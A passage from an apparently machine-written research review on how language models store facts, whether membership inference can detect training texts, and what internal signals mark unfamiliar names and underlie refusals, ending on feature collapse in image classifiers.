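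Fine-tuning worked much better on people the model had already seen in earlier training. In a variant with 128,000 people, 8,000 of them appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model learned these celebrities well and recalled about half of the details of the others. Further training on the less common people raised that share to nearly 70 percent without a sudden collapse. This suggests that the earlier exposure helped, perhaps because the model retained traces of the facts it failed to recall, or because it already knew the other half. The comparison can't separate these two effects.

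There is similar evidence from larger models. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) cites studies, including Gekhman and colleagues (2024), which report that models acquire new facts slowly in fine-tuning and can hallucinate more as a result.

### Recognizing a fact before producing it

A model's answers may understate what it has retained. Davidson and colleagues compared generation, in which a model produces an answer, with verification, in which it judges a proposed answer. They invented 150 facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease," and fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. The training data contained no questions. The verification test gave equal weight to accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a model that always answered yes would score 50 percent.

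In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a while, a model could judge proposed answers well above chance but could produce almost none of them itself. The training loss fell smoothly during this period, so the gap didn't show in the loss curve. The gap closed with more training in most models, but it never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model.

Guo and Li's memory bound suggests one reason for this order. Accepting 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones takes at least 2.5 bits per fact, while picking the right answer from 1,000 equally likely ones takes 10 bits. A model that has stored 2.5 bits can do well on a test with one wrong answer for each right one. If it judged all 1,000 candidates, it would accept about 100 wrong ones along with the right one. Davidson and colleagues didn't measure stored bits, and they also give a simpler reason, which is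 that a yes or no is one short decision, while a generated answer can go wrong at any token.

They also point out that verification is easier when the wrong answers are implausible, since "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

Verification also held up better than generation when the models were later trained on unrelated facts. Generation collapsed, while verification declined gradually and settled at a higher level. That level was higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the original facts. Models therefore keep some information about particular facts after losing the ability to produce them, and a model would need such information to notice that its answer is wrong.

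But this information doesn't show whether a fact is still current. When the researchers replaced the answers in the training text with new ones, the models switched to producing the new answers but accepted both old and new ones as correct. The new text never said the old answers were wrong. In this case, verification behaved like a record of which claims the model had seen in training, and such a record can't show which of two conflicting claims is true.

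These models learned the facts in fine-tuning, so the order could differ in pretraining. Davidson and colleagues looked for the same gap in commercial models by asking about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did better on recent and widely reported data, and verification again became reliable with less coverage than generation did. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could only infer how often each fact had appeared in training.

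### What a self-check can catch

A model has some chance of catching its own errors by judging its answers after producing them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the correct score half the time. When researchers proposed scores to it, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones.

Suppose the model makes no mistakes in judging scores for the games it can recall. The averages then imply that, for the half it can't recall, it accepts 60 percent of correct scores and 24 percent of wrong ones. If it checked its own answers for 100 games at these rates, it would keep all 50 correct answers and 12 of the 50 wrong ones. Of the answers it kept, 81 percent would be correct, compared with 50 percent before checking.

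This estimate is probably optimistic. A model's own errors are answers that it found likely, so they should be harder for it to reject than wrong scores from someone else. A test with the weekly Billboard song chart supports this. Models were asked whether a song had held a certain rank in a given week. They wrongly answered yes more often when the song had held that rank in a neighbouring week than when it was a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five weeks. When a real association leads a model to make an error, the same association can lead it to accept that error when checking.

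Longer reasoning didn't help much with either task. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. Smaller versions of the commercial models lost more of their ability to reject wrong answers than to accept right ones. This is consistent with rejection requiring extra memory, although Davidson and colleagues attribute it to a general tendency to agree with users.

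A model's willingness to abstain may also depend on the form of the question. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, refused to answer most open questions about the less widely reported data, where its answers were almost never right. The researchers think OpenAI probably trained it to do so. The model was less cautious when they proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct.

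## Can a trained model tell which texts it was trained on?

The most literal trace of individual training texts would be a record of the texts themselves. Ordinary training leaves only a faint record of most texts, and how faint depends on how much the model can store and how much text it trains on.

### How many bits a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) recounts that the figure was 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times.

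Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate a model's capacity to memorize at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carried 11 bits, and a sequence carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits, with no pattern that could shorten it. If a trained model gives a sequence the probability $p$, a compression program can use the model to store that sequence in $-\log_2 p$ bits. The number of bits this saves, compared with 704, measures how much of the sequence the model has memorized. As the researchers added training sequences, the total saving grew and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough to store about 36,000 complete sequences.

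The two estimates differ partly because Allen-Zhu and Li count knowledge of particular facts, while Morris and colleagues count everything that helps to predict a training text. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied a fact-based measure and a Morris-style measure to the same models. At ordinary 16-bit precision, the Morris-style measure gave 1.55 to 2.13 times as many bits as the fact-based one.

### When the data outgrow the model

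Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, which does contain patterns. They counted information as memorized only if a reference model, trained on more data, could not supply it. This definition is broader than excess memorization because it can include atomic facts. A model's loss on new text rose as the amount of training data approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the data exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer hold each text separately has to share information between texts, and that this sharing produces generalization.

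The models also memorized individual texts less over the same range. With enough training data, they completed training texts word for word no more often than texts they had never seen. The turning point was easy to observe because these were small models trained many times on small data sets. A large model usually trains on most of its text about once, and the text exceeds its capacity early in training.

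### Guessing from the loss

Membership inference means guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest method is to measure the model's loss on the text and guess "yes" if the loss is below a threshold. This is a membership test like a Bloom filter's, except that the items are texts and the model wasn't designed for such tests.

Morris and colleagues predicted that this method's success depends on the ratio of a model's capacity to the size of its training set. They tested the prediction on a model with 1.56 billion parameters, which can hold about 5.6 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. The training texts were again 64 tokens long. An F1 score of 50 corresponds to random guessing.

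| Training texts | Capacity per text | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 18.9 million | 297 bits | 95.9 |
| 76.8 million | 73 bits | 71.1 |
| 170.7 million | 33 bits | 54.6 |

The last row is surprising because 33 bits per text is five times what the best possible filter needs for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The model had enough capacity to keep a record of its texts, but the training loss did little to reward keeping one. The weights may also have held more evidence than the loss revealed.

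Current models are also short of capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens, or 1.9 bits for a document of 1,000 tokens. If all of its documents were different, even a perfect filter of that size would wrongly accept about a quarter of unseen documents, and the model would have no capacity left for language.

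### Why the early tests came out near chance

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and a public training set. No test had an AUROC above 0.6, except on computer code. One reason was that the models had trained on a huge amount of text roughly once. The tests worked better on other models that had made several passes over their data.

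Another reason was that unseen texts are rarely entirely new. In biomedical papers held out of training, an average of 41 percent of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a near-copy of a training text should count as a member, since the model has in effect trained on its content.

Some earlier studies reported much better results, but they often used older texts as members and newer ones as non-members. When Duan and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia, the AUROC of their best test rose from 0.58 to 0.80. Much of that gain probably came from detecting the age of the articles.

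Stronger tests do better than chance. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's loss on each text with the losses of 128 reference models, some of which had trained on that text. When the model was trained for a single pass over a typical amount of data, the AUROC was still just below 0.7. Training one small model for two passes over half the data raised it from 0.62 to 0.74.

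### What one exposure leaves behind

The most direct measurement comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers published the exact order of its training data. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. The developers' own run, which included neither document from any pair, served as the control.

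Their main analysis used 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, and the model trained once on one document from each pair. This made each token of that document about 2 percent more probable on average. The trained document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs, so training left a trace, but one too small and variable to identify most documents. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, comparing each document with its partner identified 3.8 percent of the trained documents. The comparison identified more when the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of document, especially among short forum posts. For a whole collection, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training 80 percent of the time.

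A model answering a question has no such twin for comparison. Tests that used only the trained model had AUROCs within 0.07 of chance. However, in *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) improved nearly every test they tried by repeatedly feeding a model's output back into it, because training texts kept their details for longer than unseen ones. Measuring the loss only once therefore misses some of the evidence.

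The experiment also shows that generalization makes it harder to tell whether a model trained on a particular text. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers on arXiv. Training on it raised the log-probability of other, unseen arXiv papers by 0.042 per token. Including a particular paper raised that paper's log-probability by only a further 0.023 per token. A low loss on an arXiv paper is therefore weak evidence that the model trained on it, because training on similar papers also lowers the loss.

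Later training weakens a document's effect on the model. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the run kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end.

### Repetition, dilution and size

Repetition strengthens the trace considerably. Among arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues caught 6 percent after one exposure, 14 percent after two, 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight, again at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. (The groups with repeated exposure had only about 100 pairs each, so those percentages are rough.)

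*Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues, reports a similar experiment during full pretraining. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times. For passages from little-read books, using the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens to tell which passages were in its training data gave an AUROC of 0.54 after one copy, 0.56 after four, 0.73 after 16 and 0.996 after 64.

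Texts copied the same number of times were memorized less strongly when the training data had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion, which the researchers call dilution. The larger model memorized texts after fewer copies. When the insertions stopped after the first quarter of training, the final model had not retained the inserted texts.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models, comparing texts that were in the training data with texts that weren't. They matched the two groups for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. Scores improved as models grew from 1 to 13 billion parameters but levelled off at 32 billion, and the best tests averaged an AUROC of 0.68.

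Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, found that text needed many more repetitions to be detectable. He used a searchable index of the training data to count exact copies of sentences from famous novels. The loss of OLMo 2 1B separated these sentences from slightly edited versions with an AUROC of only 0.60, and did no better for sentences with hundreds of copies than for those with fewer than ten. For famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUROC was 0.83. Dilution probably explains part of the difference from Hubble, since OLMo 2 1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens. His sentences were also only 10 to 16 words long, which gives a test little evidence.

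### Listing every diary entry

All of these tests examine a model from the outside. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to report on their own training texts. They invented between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists, each with one to eight diary entries, and made every entry a separate training document. Each entry had a heading, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", and one to eight lines of random details.

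The researchers fine-tuned models on all the diary entries and on requests to recall all of a person's entries in order. They included the answers for 90 percent of the diarists and used some of the remaining diarists for the final test. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, with no errors and nothing extra. To succeed, a model had to gather details from several documents and stop at the right point.

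With 32,000 diarists, a version of OPT with 125 million parameters answered 92 percent of the test questions correctly. Pythia with 70 million parameters answered 22 percent correctly, and the smallest Flan-T5, with about 80 million, answered 13 percent. Larger Pythia models did better. Flan-T5 began to improve only at 783 million parameters, and only on the largest data sets tried with it. Models that were large enough generally did better with more diarists, but the smallest OPT model, with 7 million parameters, got worse beyond 4,000.

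Models that failed often listed a seemingly random number of entries. A model that remembered every detail but guessed the number of entries would be right one time in eight, or 12.5 percent, close to the smallest Flan-T5's score. When the researchers merged each person's entries into a single document, all the Flan-T5 models were almost perfect. They could store the text but couldn't work out how much of it was spread over separate documents.

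The successes show that a transformer can learn to use information about how many of its training texts cover a topic. This needn't take much memory, since a number from one to eight needs only three bits per person. But the entries were numbered, so a model may have learned which entry was last without storing a total. The researchers also trained the models on this task, and ordinary pretraining contains nothing like it. Every diarist had at least one entry, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would answer "none" for someone with no entries.

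### Losing the text and keeping the fact

A model can keep the facts in its training texts but lose the record of the texts themselves. Suppose fifty web pages mention in different words that Ana lives in Lima. Each page may change the weights too little to be identified, but all fifty push them towards the same answer. In the Hubble experiments, models trained on reworded biographies could still supply people's personal details. Membership tests, by contrast, check whether a particular text was in the training data. When Duan and colleagues replaced a few words in training texts with similar ones, the tests usually classified the edited texts as unseen, although most of the information was the same.

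In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found a similar difference inside a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in stages on questions and answers about people with made-up names. With more than 90 percent accuracy, probes distinguished people who had appeared in the first of six stages from those who had appeared in the last. In another version, everyone appeared in two stages, with different questions in each. Probes then identified a question's stage only about 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Further training on a mixture of all the data removed all of the signal about questions but only some of the signal about people.

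The opposite can happen too. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned facts one after another from repeated statements. For facts it could no longer give in answer to any test question, the original statement kept about 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training.

Weak membership inference therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can't notice when it's missing a fact, even one that appears on only one page. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to all 365 dates for a stranger's birthday, then learns the date perfectly from a page of 1,000 tokens. Its loss on the date falls by $\ln 365 \approx 5.9$, but its average loss over the page falls by only 0.006 per token. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the gains of two matched documents typically differed by several times that much, so a test based on the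 whole page could easily miss a birthday that the model had learned.

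## Do models carry an internal signal of unfamiliarity, and do they act on it?

A name usually leaves a stronger trace in a model than any single text does, because it appears in many texts. Large models have internal signals that distinguish famous basketball players from invented ones, which counts against the simplest version of the thesis. If learning rules erased everything about particular cases, a model that generalizes well could not tell them apart. It is less clear how specific these signals are and how much they affect the model's answers.

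In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models had some success judging their own answers to multiple-choice and open questions. Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) read a related signal directly from a model's activations. Researchers have since investigated which parts of a network produce such signals and whether the signals concern an entity or a particular fact.

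### Features for known and unknown names

The vector that a model computes for a token mixes many properties together. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that researchers train to take such vectors apart. It approximates each vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j\, d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a fixed direction and each $a_j$ is a strength of zero or more. There are far more directions than there are numbers in $x$, but training penalizes the use of many at once, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it.

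Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders that others had trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for autoencoder features that were active at the end of known names and inactive at the end of unknown ones, or the reverse.

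The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, they separated the two groups best from about the ninth of its 26 layers onwards. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them while the model was running by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to $x$, a technique called steering. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it refuse slightly less often, and in one example it invented facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that the model could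 no longer write to the unknown-entity direction.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had only learned to predict text. So the familiarity signal formed without any reward for admitting ignorance, and chat training seems to have connected it to refusal. Predicting text may require such a signal to determine whether a lookup is worthwhile. The attention heads that fetch stored details attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names. The lookup therefore has a rough way of registering that nothing is stored, at least for whole entities.

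These interventions were large, about twice the length of the vector they changed, and had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The signal also had little influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it still leaned towards "yes".

### Refusal as the default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which map how features raise or lower one another's activity on a single prompt. They tested the model with the name Michael Batkin, which it didn't recognize. When continuing a text about him, the model wrote that he was a pickleball player, but when a user asked the assistant which sport he plays, it apologized and declined to name one.

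The refusal came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on by default. Similarly, a general feature for first names helps activate "unknown name" features, so the model treats names as unknown by default. For Michael Jordan, features linked to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the refusal.

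When the researchers tested this account by strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. Weakening the same features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan. Many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

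Refusing by default is an efficient way to test whether a name is familiar, because the model needs a trace only of the names it knows, not of the unlimited number it doesn't.

### Familiar name, missing fact

When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model refuse. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the features were inactive, and the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

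Karpathy is like Ivo in the toy store, whose name is on the list but whose language is not in the text. The model recognized Karpathy's name, which switched off the refusal, and then guessed from what it associated with him. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the entities in the question. The Polish model that Brzezinka tested had the same weakness with famous athletes.

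Models often know some facts about an entity but not others. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on several facts about each of 3,669 entities. For 1,865 of them, about half, the model recalled at least one fact and missed at least one other. Ferrando and colleagues count an entity as known once the model gives two correct answers about it, however many other facts the model lacks.

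Memory limits alone probably don't explain why a model would have a better signal for names than for facts. Under Guo and Li's bound, a test that wrongly accepts 1 percent of unknown names takes 6.6 bits per known name. With six possible facts per person, a separate test for every combination of person and attribute would take about 40 bits per person. But once the person has been recognized, one more bit per attribute is enough to mark which facts are present, so the total can stay under 13 bits. Training on text prediction may do less to encourage a model to keep those extra bits.

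A refusal, or the feature behind it, doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge, because refusal features also respond to other things. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a model that was told to act as a preschool student and then asked for the square root of 27. The role boosted an "I don't know" feature, although the model answered correctly without that instruction.

### Better recognition, more specific answers

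A model can only refuse if someone has trained it to, but even a model that only predicts text could respond to an unfamiliar name by being less specific. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Allan Peiper, who was born in the Australian state of Victoria. Someone who didn't know the state could still truthfully say he was born in Australia. The paper calls this a Gricean retreat, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that speakers try to be informative while saying only what they have grounds for.

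The researchers tested the Pythia models on the names of real people, companies and products from Wikipedia and on similar names invented by another model. They counted how often samples of both appeared in the Pythia training data. Depending on the kind of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

Probes used the models' activations at the end of each name to predict whether it was real or invented. The AUROC was above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters, and the signal was weaker in the smallest models. The probes worked best on layers just before the middle of the network, roughly where Ferrando and colleagues found their best layers. They did worst on questions about where people were born or died, possibly because more of the invented personal names happened to occur in the training data.

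This is direct evidence that larger models keep a trace of which names appeared in their training data. It isn't conclusive, because a probe might also detect a style shared by the invented names. The researchers tried to prevent this by asking for names from similar backgrounds, but real names that are absent from the training data would make a stronger test.

The models didn't respond to the signal by falling back on more general answers. The 1.4-billion and 12-billion-parameter models mostly gave specific answers, whether the name was real or invented. Because one unlucky word could have committed a model to a specific answer, the researchers also compared the probabilities of prewritten answers. Some were general and correct, such as "his hometown", while others were specific and wrong. Small models favoured the general answers, while larger ones favoured the specific answers. Giving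 a model more background about an invented person strengthened its preference for specific answers.

Larger Pythia models are therefore better at recognizing names and more inclined to give specific answers when the name is unfamiliar. But the specific answers may be good text prediction, since on Wikipedia the words "Allan Peiper was born in" nearly always precede a place name, whoever the person is. The Pythia models never learned to act as assistants, so nothing in their training rewarded a safer answer.

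### Refusing because of a date

Chat models learn to refuse, but the triggers for refusal differ between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave three small chat models 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended.

All three models answered between 30 and 32 percent of questions correctly, but their refusal rates on recent events differed widely. Of the recent-event questions it didn't answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5 percent. Qwen3-1.7B refused about a third, and Gemma 2 2B was in between. Since the models were about equally accurate, the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them after pretraining.

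Qwen refused 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It never refused a question about an obscure earlier fact, although it got two thirds of those wrong. Nearly all the questions about recent events mentioned a year, so Qwen could often identify them from the date alone. A rule based on dates needs no record of particular facts, and it doesn't help with gaps in older knowledge.

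Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and refuses only when something marks the question as unanswerable, the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. When steered towards refusal on questions it had answered wrongly, Qwen began nearly all its replies with a typical refusal phrase, such as one starting "As of". But only 30 percent of the replies were refusals; in the rest, it went on to answer. Steering it away from refusal turned 77 percent of its refusals into wrong answers, so Qwen hadn't been withholding answers it knew. The direction that Kazei changed mainly controlled how the reply began.

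### Is there a signal for the particular fact?

Tamoyan and colleagues looked for a signal that depends on the fact as well as the name. They gave models prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is" and trained probes on the activations just before the answer. They called a fact known if most of the answer's tokens ranked among the model's top 500 predictions and forgotten if most ranked in the bottom 30 percent of its vocabulary, and they excluded the cases in between.

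For Gemma 2 2B, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90 on held-out prompts and an accuracy of 82 percent, with the two classes nearly balanced. The signal was absent from the smallest Pythia model and appeared early in the training of a larger one. Putting an unrelated sentence before the prompt lowered accuracy only to 79 percent, but other facts about the same entity lowered it to 65 percent. The larger drop matters because a conversation often covers several facts about one person.

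These results probably overstate how well a probe can detect what the model knows. An answer could count as "known" even if it ranked 400th among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, in which case the model would say something else. Leaving out the middle cases also made the two groups easier to separate. The probe might also rely partly on the kind of question. Any plausible year probably ranks in the top 500, so the release date of an obscure film could count as known even if the model had never learned it.

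In a test closer to the practical problem, Ferrando and colleagues took questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered without refusing and looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activated on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. So the model had some internal indication that an answer would be wrong, but the signal was much weaker than the one for unfamiliar names.

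Kazei's experiments show why a probe's accuracy can mislead. He compared each probe with simple classifiers that used only the question's words, its subject and his estimate of its difficulty. On his own questions, Qwen's activations predicted correct answers at most 3 percentage points better than these classifiers, so the probe had mostly picked up how hard the question looked.

Llama did much better. On balanced samples from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, a probe of its activations beat the question-only classifiers by 25 points, compared with 4 for Qwen. The margin was only 6 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei excluded refusals or applied the probe to another set of questions. He suspects the cause was later training, since Llama's developers had trained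 it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

### Do the activations hold more than the output?

A probe can find a signal that the model's output probabilities already contain, in which case one could get the same information without the probe. Several studies have therefore compared probes with output probabilities.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran 50 questions through a model, each with the right answer attached and then with wrong ones. They averaged the differences between the resulting activations to get a direction, then scored new answers by how far their activations lie along it. On a set of science questions, this method picked the right answer 66.5 percent of the time with Gemma 2 2B, compared with 44.4 percent for choosing the answer with the highest probability.

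That comparison is weak because the probability of an answer's text depends on how common its wording is as well as on whether it is true. A model might do much better if it were shown all the options and chose a letter. Armstrong and colleagues found an even larger advantage, 38 to 52 percentage points across five models, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But a direction found with science questions didn't work on TruthfulQA, so it doesn't represent correctness in general.

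*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes a stricter test, which added activations to an error detector that already used the output. On a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, the activations worked well alone but raised the combined AUROC by only 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model, because the output-based detector was already close to perfect. On multiple-choice questions, the activations were less accurate alone but raised the combined AUROC by 0.03 and 0.06, respectively.

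More evidence for hidden knowledge comes from questions with numerical answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model, trained on a language model's activations with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answer did. The advantage was clearest for less common statistics, and the finding held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. But a written answer gives a single figure without the probabilities behind it, and the linear model had labelled examples to learn from.

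The modest gains over output-based detection are only weak evidence that models accurately sense internally whether each answer is right but fail to express it. They don't contradict the evidence for familiarity features, which concern names rather than the correctness of an answer. Altering those features changed the models' behaviour. The modest gains also don't show that knowability signals are missing, because a signal can be equally visible in the output probabilities, like the lower confidence about strangers that Zucchet and colleagues measured. The models' written answers may still leave that signal out.

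### What the words alone reveal

Most users see only the text a model produces. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested what users can learn from that text, using four chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 200 questions, half had factual answers and half invited the models to make something up, for instance by asking about nonexistent people and diseases.

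The models tended to state more confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. As a predictor of correct answers, their stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing the scores would in principle give 0.64 to 0.72, so stated confidence did carry information about correctness. It is doubtful that this would work elsewhere, because the inverse relationship may depend on the many questions designed to make models invent answers.

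Length was another clue, since invented answers tended to be longer, but it reached only 0.63. The entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens at each step, reached 0.76. Mason and Anand used these clues to choose which answers a checker should verify, and replaced any invented answers it found with "I don't know". Without checking, the models responded appropriately 75.8 percent of the time. Checking a fifth of the answers raised this to 82.8 percent when they were chosen by length and 86.7 percent when they were chosen by entropy.

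However, entropy failed to identify invented citations. The models produced them more confidently than real ones, probably because the format is easy to imitate, while a real citation requires specific details.

Mason and Anand also prove that some kinds of honesty are impossible for a model whose response depends only on the question. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study found. An honest model should, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, report the finding if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. But the question is the same in both cases, so the model must report and abstain with the same probabilities in both. Those two probabilities would then add up to at least $2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is more than 1 whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

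The proof treats the model as fixed, but a real model's weights depend on its training text, which may differ based on whether the study exists. If the weights keep a trace of that difference, the model can respond differently in the two cases. The result therefore applies only to models without such a trace, which fits the view that abstention is a membership test.

Another of their theorems shows that training on a supervisor's rewards can't teach a model to tell invented answers from true ones if the supervisor lacks the resources to check them. Both kinds of answer look the same to the supervisor, so they earn the same reward. Adding supervisors who see only the same text doesn't help. Mason and Anand limit this result to checking answers after a model is in use, because people who prepare training data can take the time to establish which answers are true.

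## Does compression also hide unfamiliar inputs in image classifiers?

Compression is hard to vary on its own in language models, because changing the training text changes both the facts and the rules. Image classifiers allow a more direct test, because researchers can vary how strongly a classifier's internal representation is compressed and count how many unfamiliar images it mistakes for familiar ones. The results are mixed. Classifiers lose information that would expose some unfamiliar images, but squeezing each class into a tighter cluster sometimes makes unfamiliar images easier to detect.

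Most of a classifier's layers turn a picture into a vector of features, and the last layer uses that vector to choose among fixed classes, such as cat or truck. Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input differs in kind from the training data. A "familiar" image in these tests belongs to one of the trained classes but was not in the training set. The detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

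### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues named the problem in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) and illustrated it with inputs made of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which both nearly always lie between −3 and 3. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional errors, so the best classifier ignores $x_2$. It classifies (1, 1000) as positive, just as it would (1, 0), although the training data contained nothing like (1, 1000). If the features keep only $x_1$, they are identical for both inputs, and no detector that reads the features can tell the inputs apart.

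Whether the classifier should flag (1, 1000) depends on what the numbers measure, which the labels don't show. If they are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about such an extreme value. If $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, apply similar reasoning to features that all the training images share. If every image shows colon tissue under a microscope, knowing that it is a microscope image doesn't help tell the classes apart. They prove that a classifier that keeps only the information needed to predict the labels keeps none about the type of image. They then fine-tuned a standard ResNet50 network on colon tissue and used its confidence in its top answer to detect unfamiliar images. The detection error was 53 percent on other types of image, and 38 percent on handwritten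 digits alone.

Real networks don't compress as completely as the theorem assumes. With the same network, a detector that measured the distance from an image's features to those of each class had an error of only 12.5 percent. The features therefore still contained much of the missing information, but the network's confidence didn't reflect it.

### Networks that preserve distances

One remedy is to make the network keep different inputs apart. A bi-Lipschitz constraint requires that, for any two inputs $a$ and $b$,

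$$K_L\, d(a,b) \le d(f(a), f(b)) \le K_U\, d(a,b)$$

where $f$ computes the features, $d$ is a distance, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower limit prevents feature collapse. In the two-number example, (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 units apart, so their features must be at least $1000\,K_L$ apart. The upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

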